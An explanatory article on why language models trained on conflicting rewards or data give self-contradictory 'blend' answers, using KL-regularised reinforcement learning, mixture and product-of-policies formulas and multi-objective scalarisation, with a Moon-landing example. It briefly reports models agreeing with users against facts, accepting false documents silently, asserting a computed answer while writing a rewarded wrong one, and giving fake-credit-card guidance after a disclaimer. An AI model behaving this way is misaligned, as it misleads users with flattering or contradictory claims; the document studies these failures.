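# Incoherent compromise answers from language models with conflicting objectives

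## What an incoherent compromise answer is

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It is trained on a large body of writing and usually also on judgements of its answers. Sometimes its training or prompt favours two answers that cannot both be true. An incoherent compromise answer, or blend, is a reply that asserts parts of both without saying how they fit together.

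Suppose someone asks a model whether people landed on the Moon in July 1969, and gets this (invented) reply:

> Yes, Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969, though no crewed landing took place that year.

A landing on 20 July 1969 is a crewed landing in 1969, so at least one half of the reply is false. Even someone who believes NASA faked the mission would have to call the reply wrong. A generous reading can't reconcile the two halves, because the dates leave no ambiguity. By contrast, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question of who was President of the United States in 2025. Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump after that, so a reply naming both men can be correct if it gives the dates.

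Researchers have studied conflicting instructions, conflicting evidence and self-contradictory replies, mostly in separate experiments. Few experiments follow a single conflict from training to a contradictory answer, so much of any explanation of compromise answers is inferred from how training works.

### What a conflict can produce

Three answers to the Moon question will serve for all the later calculations:

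- A (affirm): "Yes, Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969."
- D (deny): "No, no crewed landing on the Moon took place in 1969."
- B (blend): "Yes, Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969, though no crewed landing took place that year."

A is true and D is false, but most of the mathematics requires only that they be mutually exclusive. When a model's objectives favour both A and D, B is one of several possible results.

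| Result | What the model does | The Moon question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean choice | Follows one target and drops the other | A alone, or D alone |
| Qualified answer | States a condition, a probability or an open conflict, and stays coherent | "Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on 20 July 1969. The article you pasted denies it, and I think the article is wrong." |
| Separate answers for each side | Answers once per side and labels each answer | "NASA's records: yes, on 20 July 1969. Your article: no." |
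| Blend | Asserts parts of both and leaves them unreconciled | B |
| Swinging back and forth | Asserts one answer, drops it for the other, returns | "Yes, on 20 July 1969. No, nobody landed that year. Wait, they did." |
| Different clean choices on different samples | Gives one coherent answer per run, but not always the same one | First run: A. Second run: D. |

An answer that commits to one side is coherent, but it can still be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that in May 2024 told users to put glue in pizza sauce. It had repeated a joke from a forum thread, without contradicting itself. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this as silent adoption, in which the model accepts a false document without flagging a conflict. The study took multiple-choice questions that all five of its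 models could answer unaided and added a document arguing for a wrong option. Only about a third of the replies flagged the conflict. A reply that flags the conflict and then commits to a side counts as a qualified answer, even if that side is wrong.

Separate answers contain the same incompatible sentences as a blend, but each sentence is labeled as part of one answer. Pham and Tran mention an earlier system, DisentQA, whose developers trained it to give one answer from the supplied text and one from its own memory, side by side, without choosing between them. Removing the labels from such a pair would make it very close to B.

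A reply is a blend only if it makes incompatible claims about the same thing under the same conditions and withdraws neither. This is roughly the test that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote for an automated judge in *Beyond Correctness*. Two published figures could be mistaken for rates of blending. One comes from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how seven models respond to false statements in five languages. In requests for reading material or search terms built around a false statement, 29.4% of the replies both affirmed the statement and pushed back against it. But the study counts praise as affirmation, so a reply that calls a claim "excellent and insightful" and then refutes it counts as mixed, even though its content is consistent. The study also counts a reply as affirming if it confirms that the statement is true or valid, so some of the 29.4% may well be blends, but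 the figure does not separate them out.

The other figure counts replies labelled "compromise". In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas of equal standing, such as a buyer and a seller, and sorted the replies by how they handled the clash. One persona dominated in 45% of replies, 30% were compromises, 23% kept the two apart and 2% were refusals. The scheme defines a compromise as a single integrated position. A price halfway between what the buyer and the seller want is a coherent compromise, but the Moon landing has no halfway point. The scheme also has no label for contradiction, so a reply like B could have gone under compromise or into the residual category, which stayed almost empty.

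The same experiment suggests that the result depends on how the prompt presents the two personas as well as on the conflict between them. Replies more often kept the personas apart when the prompt named them one after the other, and one persona dominated more often when the prompt ran their traits together without naming them. Paraphrasing a single prompt changed the pattern only about a ninth as much.

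Swinging back and forth is known mostly from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic called it "answer thrashing" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the published transcript, the model kept calculating that a triangle had an area of 24 but kept writing 48. Swinging can end in a clean choice, but this episode ended in a real blend, with closing lines that derived 24 and then gave the area as 48. It took place during training, and Anthropic did not see distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

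A blend is most easily confused with different clean choices on different samples. A model that returns A on half its runs and D on the other half is inconsistent across samples, but each reply is coherent, so a person who asks once will notice nothing odd. Dhingra similarly distinguishes diversity across several responses from several views within one response. Measurements can miss this difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, to detect conflicts within a model's memory. This would detect the half-and-half model, but a model that returned B every time would score zero.

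### Where the conflict comes from

Developers often train a model on more than one reward, which is a number that measures how good an answer is. Suppose one reward measures accuracy and another measures agreement with the user, and the user thinks NASA faked the Moon landings. The accuracy reward favours saying the landings happened, and the agreement reward favours saying they were faked. The developers need one number to train on, so they combine the two rewards, usually by a weighted sum. This step is called scalarisation. For example, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on a reward for correct answers, and subtracted 0.02 for a logical contradiction and 0.05 for leaked working. Their two goals do not require opposite answers, so the example shows how developers add rewards but is not evidence that adding them produces blended answers.

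Raters may also disagree. If some prefer A and others prefer D, a reward model fitted to all their choices has to give each answer a single score. Dhingra notes that averaging over diverse preferences produces uniform policies that fail to distinguish between users. That finding is about a loss of variety between users. Whether the uniform answer is ever contradictory is a separate question.

Lee and colleagues put two conflicting personas in a single prompt, gave neither priority, and asked the models directly whether the two were compatible. The models answered that they were not in 72% of these checks. In ordinary replies under the same instructions, they stated the incompatibility only 22% of the time and mentioned some tension without stating it in another 36%. Failure to detect the conflict therefore cannot fully explain why the models often did not disclose it.

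Finally, an answer the model stored in training may differ from one it works out or reads. In the triangle example, a stored answer conflicted with a computed one. Anthropic traced the conflict to a wrong label in the training data, which had rewarded the model for answering 48. When the rival answer comes from a document, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a standard division into conflicts between supplied text and the model's memory, between two supplied texts, and within the model's memory. Conflict within memory typically shows up as different answers when the same question is worded differently, which is again inconsistency across samples.

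### How training shapes the answers

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers the standard methods at book length. Only a few of them matter for blends.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

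π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The resulting distribution over answers, π, is the model's policy. A and B begin with the same words, so their probabilities differ only because of what follows "20 July 1969". In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to raise the probability of the token that came next in real text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

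Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a smaller set of example answers written by people or other models. Developers exclude the prompt's tokens from the penalty, so the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions. The method trains the model to reproduce a given text token by token, without explicitly comparing a good answer with a worse one.

A reward model supplies that comparison. Developers show raters two answers to one prompt, record which they prefer, and train a model to give each answer a score r that fits the choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns a gap between scores into a probability of preference:

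P(raters prefer A to D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(D)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change it. Each answer gets a single score as a whole, and the formula has no term for whether the two halves of B agree with each other. B's contradiction will lower its score only if training on the raters' choices led the reward model to score such answers lower.

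In reinforcement learning the model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases their scores too far can degenerate into repetition or nonsense. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model as it stood after fine-tuning. The training looks for the policy that maximises

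average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words: take the answers that the new policy gives, see how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. As a formula, for one prompt:

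KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all answers y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

As an invented example of how this affects a blend, suppose the reference policy gives A with probability 0.50, D with 0.45 and B with 0.05. A new policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.50), or about 0.69 using natural logarithms. One that always answers B has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.00. With β at 0.1, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.30, so B would need a reward at least 0.23 higher than A's for always blending to beat always affirming. The penalty is larger for answers the reference policy rarely gives, so it gives little protection against blending if that policy already blends often. Some developers omit the penalty; Wang and colleagues, for example, set β to zero.

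The order of the two policies matters. KL(π ‖ π₀) is large when the new policy favours answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave, but it rises only modestly when a common answer disappears. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is large when the new policy stops giving answers that the reference policy often gave. In the Moon example, KL(π₀ ‖ π) grows without limit as the probability of D falls to zero, while KL(π ‖ π₀), the version used in reinforcement learning, increases only modestly.

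## Mixtures, products and means: what training on two targets aims at

Some training methods really do aim at a point between two targets. Suppose a program has to predict a number, the training data contain −1 half the time and +1 the other half, and the penalty is the squared distance between prediction and target. If the program always predicts m, its average penalty is

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

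When half the targets are +1 and half are −1, the average squared error is smallest at m = 0, which never occurs in the data. Predicting +1 every time would be exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is 2 instead of 1, because squaring penalizes one error of 2 more than two errors of 1. If 70% of the targets were +1, the best prediction would be 0.4. This is mode-averaging, in which the program's output falls between two modes and matches neither.

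A language model can spread probability over several outputs, so whether its policy ends up between two modes depends on which distributions the model can represent and how training measures a mismatch. B looks like the verbal version of predicting 0, but the same explanation may therefore not apply.

### Why a language model need not average

Take a target distribution with two equal, narrow peaks at −1 and +1, and a model that can represent only a single bell curve. The model can't match the target, so the best fit depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Forward KL, or KL(target ‖ model), mainly penalises missing part of the target, and reverse KL, or KL(model ‖ target), mainly penalises straying outside it. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergences for two candidate curves are:

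| Bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (standard deviation 1.02), centred on 0 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Narrow (standard deviation 0.2), centred on +1 | 24 | 0.69 |

Minimising forward KL selects the wide curve, which is highest at 0, where the target has almost no probability. Researchers call this behaviour mass-covering or mode-covering. Minimising reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it selects the narrow curve, which misses half of the target. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) gives this standard account for small "student" models that learn to imitate larger "teacher" models.

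Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, and the usual penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if a flexible model fully minimises either divergence, it ends up close to the whole target, with both peaks. The contrast between blends from fine-tuning and clean choices from reinforcement learning depends on the model being too restricted to fit the target.

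A language model is flexible in this sense, at least roughly. It can start with "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half, and then continue each answer consistently. Suppose the training examples are half A and half D. If the model gives B a probability of b and splits the rest equally between A and D, its average penalty is

−log((1 − b)/2) = log 2 − log(1 − b)

The penalty is smallest when b is zero. Giving B, the midpoint, a probability of 10% raises it from 0.69 to 0.80. Under squared error, by contrast, the midpoint was the best possible prediction.

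*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that covering all the training data forces a model to "fill in the gaps" by giving probability to sequences it has never seen. The formula requires only that the model cover the data. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer in the data, but giving probability to answers outside the data never lowers it. A lookup table that stored how often each training answer occurred would minimise the penalty without filling any gaps. Real models fill gaps because the same parameters serve many different prompts and answers. This lets them write new sentences and could also lead them to write B, but the cause would be how the model generalises, not the direction of the divergence.

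*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a restricted model failed in different ways under two training objectives. The model generated sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was valid if its last symbol matched its first. The model chose the third symbol based only on the second, without access to the first. The best fit under forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the starting model. The other 61% began with one symbol and ended with another, rather like an answer that opens with "Yes" and closes with a denial. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty made the same model's output mostly valid but much less varied. With β at 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of the output. With β at 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%.

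A modern language model can read everything it has written so far, so it doesn't have this limitation. But Dymetman also cites proofs that, for some simple tests, no model that writes token by token can exactly match the distribution of passing answers. So the claim that language models are flexible enough to avoid averaging is a good approximation, but it doesn't always hold exactly.

### Fine-tuning on conflicting examples aims at a mixture

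Suppose developers collect example answers to the Moon question from two sources. A share w comes from policy π₁, which mostly affirms the landing, and the remaining 1 − w comes from policy π₂, which mostly denies it. The average fine-tuning penalty for a new policy π is

−Σ [ w·π₁(y) + (1 − w)·π₂(y) ] · log π(y)

The bracketed term is the mixture of the two policies, m. The whole expression equals the entropy of m, which training can't change, plus KL(m ‖ π), so it is smallest when π equals m.

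This limits how often an ideally fine-tuned model would blend. The probability of B in a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in the two sources, so it can't be higher than in the source that blends more. If neither source ever blends, the ideal model never does either, and gives A on some samples and D on others. If the prompts also reveal which source the answer came from, the ideal model gives A for one kind of prompt and D for the other.

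### Adding rewards aims at a product

For a single reward r, the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a simple formula:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman gives a short proof. Taking the logarithm of π/π\* and averaging over the answers that π produces gives

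KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (average reward)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training maximises the left side. Z doesn't depend on π, so the right side is largest when KL(π ‖ π\*) is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore fits π to π\* by minimising the reverse KL.

Now suppose there are two rewards. Let π₁ be the best policy for r₁ alone and π₂ the best policy for r₂ alone, with the same reference policy and the same β. If the developers train on the weighted sum w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, the formula gives

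π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(w·r₁(y)/β) · e^((1−w)·r₂(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". From the single-reward formula, e^(r₁/β) is proportional to π₁/π₀, and likewise for the second reward. Substituting both:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^w · (π₂(y)/π₀(y))^(1−w) = π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w)

The weights sum to 1, so the reference policy cancels and leaves a product of policies, or weighted geometric average. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this relationship to combine trained models without retraining them. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) used it to predict what training on a new reward would produce.

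The result is exact only if π₁ and π₂ are the true optima for their rewards. It also depends on the weights. If the developers add the two rewards at full strength, which has the same effect as averaging them and halving β, the reference policy no longer cancels.

### The Moon example in numbers

An arithmetic average of a large number and a tiny one is still fairly large, but their geometric average is small. This makes a big difference to B. Suppose policy 1 nearly always affirms the landing, policy 2 nearly always denies it, and both occasionally blend. These probabilities are invented:

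| Policy | A (affirm) | B (blend) | D (deny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Policy 2 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Equal mixture | 47.55% | 4.9% | 47.55% |
| Equal product | 27.9% | 44.3% | 27.9% |

For the product, A and D each get √(0.95 × 0.001), or about 0.031, and B gets √(0.049 × 0.049), which is 0.049. Dividing each by their total, about 0.111, gives the last row. The product gives the blended answer about 44% of the time, although each policy alone gives it only 4.9% of the time.

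B does well because it is the only answer to which both policies give more than a negligible probability, not because it is contradictory. Suppose each policy also gave a qualified answer 4.9% of the time, and its favourite answer 90.1% of the time. In the equal product, B and the qualified answer would then get 31% each, and A and D 19% each. A refusal or a change of subject could gain in the same way. How often a product gives a blended answer therefore depends on which other answers both policies sometimes give.

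It also depends on the probabilities and weights. In each row below, policy 2 is policy 1 with A and D swapped:

| Policy 1 (A, B, D) | Weights on policies 1 and 2 | B in the mixture | B in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 4.9%, 0.1% | 50:50 | 4.9% | 44.3% |
| 95%, 4.9%, 0.1% | 80:20 | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| 70%, 5%, 25% | 50:50 | 5% | 5.6% |
| 99.89%, 0.01%, 0.1% | 50:50 | 0.01% | 0.16% |

With weights of 80:20, A takes 82% of the product and B loses most of its advantage. In the third row the policies disagree only mildly, so each gives the other's most likely answer a moderate probability, and the product is close to the mixture. In the last row both policies give B almost no probability. The product multiplies that probability by 16, but B is still rare, and the result is close to an even choice between A and D. If either policy gave B zero probability, the product would too.

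With equal weights, B becomes the most common answer when its probability is higher than the geometric mean of the probabilities of A and D. In the main example this threshold is about 3.1%. The product formula therefore shows that adding conflicting rewards can make an uncommon blend the most common answer, provided that each reward penalises B much less than the opposite answer. It doesn't show that adding conflicting rewards generally leads to blends.

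### How well the product formula predicts real training

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the formula against training runs. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on 20 rewards that a program could compute from the text, such as formality, readability and diversity of vocabulary. They also trained models on combinations of 2 to 16 of these rewards, and checked whether a product of the single-reward models predicted the results. The product recovered most of the reward gained by training, and its errors were often about as large as the difference between two runs of the same training. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward measured correctness and the other depended on the length of the response. The product came close to the jointly trained model on both accuracy and length, while each single-reward model matched it on at most one.

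This is decent evidence that the formula describes real training, with some adjustments. For training methods that discard the scale of a reward, the researchers also tested a version in which they strengthened the product by a correction factor. They also applied the formula one token at a time, which introduces its own errors. More importantly for blends, rewards for formality and readability don't favor opposite answers to a factual question, and the experiments measured rewards and lengths but didn't count contradictions.

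An example in Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, comes closer. They proved that changing β has the same effect as changing the weights in a product of the reference policy and one trained policy. A product can therefore arise even from a single reward, if the reward conflicts with what the reference policy already does. To illustrate, they asked Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions when all the weight was on the reference policy, and advised against the idea when all the weight was on the trained policy. With a weight of one sixth on the trained policy, it wrote that it did not condone crime, then gave a general overview of how to make one.

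The reply combines parts of two responses that the policies on either side gave separately. It isn't a blend in the strict sense, because disapproving of a crime doesn't logically contradict explaining it. This is also a single illustrative example.

Another shortcut developers sometimes use is to average the parameters (the numbers inside the network) of two models. The result is neither a mixture nor a product of the models' policies. Shi and colleagues showed that averaging parameters, in any proportion, isn't guaranteed to produce the best model for a weighted sum of rewards. With three equally weighted objectives, their product-based method achieved 12.8% more overall reward than parameter averaging.

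### The "Alice and Bob" experiment

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (July 2026) deliberately built a mixture and studied how reinforcement learning changed it. They put one of two labels in front of each multiple-choice question from the ARC-Easy benchmark, then wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question has one label and refuses when it has the other. Bob does the reverse. The questions Alice answers are "Alice's set", and the questions Bob answers are "Bob's set". The two sets contain the same questions and differ only in the label.

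Every example answer began with the character's name, as in "I am Alice", followed by the chosen option or a refusal code. Combining 375 questions with two labels and two characters gave 1,500 examples. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, on all of them, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

After fine-tuning, the model began its answers as Alice and as Bob about equally often on both sets. When the researchers supplied the name, the rest of the answer followed that character's rule. This is as expected if fine-tuning aims at a mixture, in which each answer comes from a single policy, chosen at random with roughly equal probability.

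The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions from Alice's set. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on Alice's set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering as Alice | About 50% | About 100% |
| Accuracy on Alice's set | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on Bob's set | 40% | 0% |

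The original model scored 65.1%, so the trained model had kept most of its ability to answer the questions. It scored zero on Bob's set because it now answered as Alice, who refuses those questions. Training on Bob's set instead gave similar results with the roles reversed.

If the model answered as Alice twice as often, its accuracy on Alice's set should have roughly doubled, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to always taking the most probable token when they measured accuracy, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%.

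They also analysed a simplified version in which the policies stay fixed and training changes only their weights. Each policy i has a score ηᵢ, and its weight wᵢ is proportional to e^ηᵢ. If rᵢ is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Policies with above-average reward gain weight, which raises the average that other policies must exceed to gain weight themselves. The researchers proved that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that start with more weight increase their lead over the rest.

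Accuracy on the untrained set also fell to zero in every run with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Training on three labels selected the one policy that answered all three. The results were less consistent when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. After training favoured a policy that reasoned in Chinese, the model occasionally went back to English on the untrained set.

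This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a mixture and that reinforcement learning can then select one of its policies. It is weaker evidence against blends, because opening with a name commits the model to one character in the first few words, which most real answers don't do. The experiment also used only one reward, and one policy clearly earned more of it than the other. The product formula can favour B when a model is trained on two opposed rewards at once, which this experiment didn't test.

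### What decides whether training collapses

Researchers often call the loss of variety in reinforcement learning "mode collapse", and the usual account blames the direction of the KL penalty: reverse KL seeks a single mode, so a forward KL penalty should preserve more of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that one should look instead at the policy that the whole objective aims at. From the formula for π\*, the relative probability of any two answers is

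log( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. A policy that has collapsed onto one answer can therefore be the correct solution to the problem the developers set, and better optimisation won't restore variety.

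If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two answers keep their original ratio whatever the value of β. If the less common answer has the higher reward, which answer ends up more likely depends on β. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at a β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

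Replacing the penalty with a forward KL doesn't reliably make the policy cover every mode. It changes the formula for the best policy, but the training as a whole still doesn't minimise a forward KL. The October 2025 version of the paper concluded that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. The abstract of the ICLR version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives the type of KL a somewhat larger role, because it affects both the target and how training approaches it. Both versions reject the rule that forward KL leads to mode coverage and reverse KL to mode collapse.

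The same formula shows how the strength of the penalty affects B. With the reference policy from the earlier KL example (A at 50%, D at 45% and B at 5%) and the rewards that produced the 44% blend rate, doubling β reduces B to 17%, and halving it raises B to 92%. B has the highest combined reward in this example, so when the model collapses to giving one answer nearly every time, that answer is the blend rather than A or D.

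If A and D instead tied for the highest combined reward and B scored lower, a very small β would leave A with about 53% and D with 47%, the same ratio as in the reference policy. Ideally, the model would then make different clean choices on different samples, but training may not preserve this balance. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The formula predicts a lasting preference for 1, but it doesn't predict runs that settle on 2, so the course of training must matter as well as its target. Part of the explanation may be that an early lead tends to grow, as in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues, although their proof didn't include a KL penalty.

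*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different change to the rewards. Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of answers that score above a threshold so that all of them have the same probability in the target. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced the two numbers about equally often. For the Moon question, if only A and D passed the threshold, the target would split its probability evenly between two coherent answers. If B also passed, it would be as likely as A or D in the target.

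## When adding rewards makes the blend score highest

Whether the blend earns the highest combined reward depends on how much credit each reward gives an answer that only partly satisfies it and on how the developers combine the rewards.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of training with several rewards at once. Each outcome gets a vector, a list with one number for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate electricity, irrigate farmland and prevent floods. For the Moon question, let the two numbers be the earlier rewards for accuracy and for agreement with the doubting user:

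- A scores (1, 0).
- D scores (0, 1).
- B scores (b, b), where b is somewhere between 0 and 1.

One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer dominates it. All three answers here are Pareto-optimal, even if b is small, because B beats A on agreement and beats D on accuracy. B's contradiction doesn't change this because neither score measures it.

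Developers choose between Pareto-optimal answers by scalarisation, which turns each answer's vector of rewards into one number. Researchers call the rule for doing this a utility function. The most common one is a weighted sum, but there are others.

### The blend's score under a weighted sum

If accuracy has weight w and agreement has weight 1 − w, A scores w and D scores 1 − w. B scores b whatever the weights are, so it comes first when b is greater than both w and 1 − w:

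1 − b < w < b

| Weight on accuracy | A | D | B if b = 0.7 | B if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.7** (highest) | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When b is 0.7, the blend wins at every weight between 0.3 and 0.7. When b is 0.3, it never wins, because one of the two weights is always at least 0.5. The dividing line is b = 0.5, where the blend does as well as an even split between A and D.

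*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2014) describes a mining company in the second situation. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but no weighted sum will select it. The survey treats this as a limitation of weighted sums, since the owner's preference is reasonable. The same limitation is useful against contradictory answers, because a weighted sum can't select a blend that earns only 0.3 from each reward.

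The best answer also changes abruptly. With b at 0.7, B remains the best answer as the weight on accuracy rises from 0.31 to 0.69, but A has replaced it by 0.71. Hayes and colleagues criticise the common practice of guessing the weights, training, and adjusting them based on the result, partly because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Developers who tried only weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 could conclude that weighting has no effect on blending.

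Both surveys also mention interpreting the weights as the probabilities that each objective is the one that counts, an idea that goes back to work by White and Kim in 1980. On this reading, B is a hedge, because with b at 0.7 it earns 0.7 whichever objective counts, while A earns either 1 or 0. Blending can therefore be the best strategy for a model trained on a weighted sum, even when optimisation works correctly.

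Suppose the developers also subtract a penalty from any answer that contradicts itself. At equal weights, A and D score 0.5 and B scores 0.7 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.2 puts B last. Equal weights are the best case for B, so the same penalty also keeps B from scoring highest at any other weighting. If a detector catches only half of all contradictions, the penalty must be twice as large. The 0.02 that Wang and colleagues subtracted for a contradiction would change the highest-scoring answer here only if b were between 0.50 and 0.52.

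The highest-scoring answer isn't necessarily the most common one. With the earlier reference policy (A at 50%, D at 45% and B at 5%), equal weights and β at 0.1, the ideal trained model would give B 28% of the time if b were 0.7 and 0.7% of the time if b were 0.3.

### Scoring each answer or the average of many

With a weighted sum, it doesn't matter whether developers combine the two rewards for each answer and then average, or average each reward over many answers and then combine. With other rules it can matter a lot. Suppose the developers want to serve both objectives, so they use the smaller of the two rewards as the utility, and b is 0.3:

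| What the model does | Utility of each answer, averaged | Utility of the average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives B | **0.3** | 0.3 |
| Gives A or D on a coin flip | 0 | **0.5** |

Every A scores zero on agreement and every D scores zero on accuracy, so the first method scores the coin flip at zero. The second method first averages the rewards to (0.5, 0.5), then takes the smaller of these, which is 0.5. The first method therefore selects the blend, while the second prefers a clean A on some samples and a clean D on others.

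Researchers call the first criterion expected scalarised returns (ESR) and the second scalarised expected returns (SER). Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, some late days are fine as long as the commuter is usually on time, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

Pareto optimality also depends on this distinction. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the standard definition compares policies by their average rewards, which makes it an SER definition. By that definition, always giving B is not Pareto-optimal when b is 0.3, because the coin flip has a higher average on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues discuss almost the same case, with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Choosing between the first two at random averages 1.5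 on each objective, compared with 1 for always choosing the third.

For a factual question, ESR seems more appropriate, because a person who asks once gets one answer, not an average. It is also easier to apply to a language model. Hayes and colleagues explain that applying a non-linear utility to each outcome breaks many reinforcement learning methods, because those methods add up rewards over time. This problem doesn't arise if each complete answer gets a single score at the end, so developers can apply any rule to that answer's rewards. But under ESR, the smaller-reward rule scores B above A and D whenever b is above zero, whereas a weighted sum selects B only if b is above 0.5.

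Less extreme rules for balancing objectives have the same effect to a lesser degree. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a weighted sum gives no control over how balanced the results are. They studied systems that serve several users, and proposed giving the largest weight to whichever user is worst off. With two rewards and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an answer's utility is

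0.8 × (smaller reward) + 0.2 × (larger reward)

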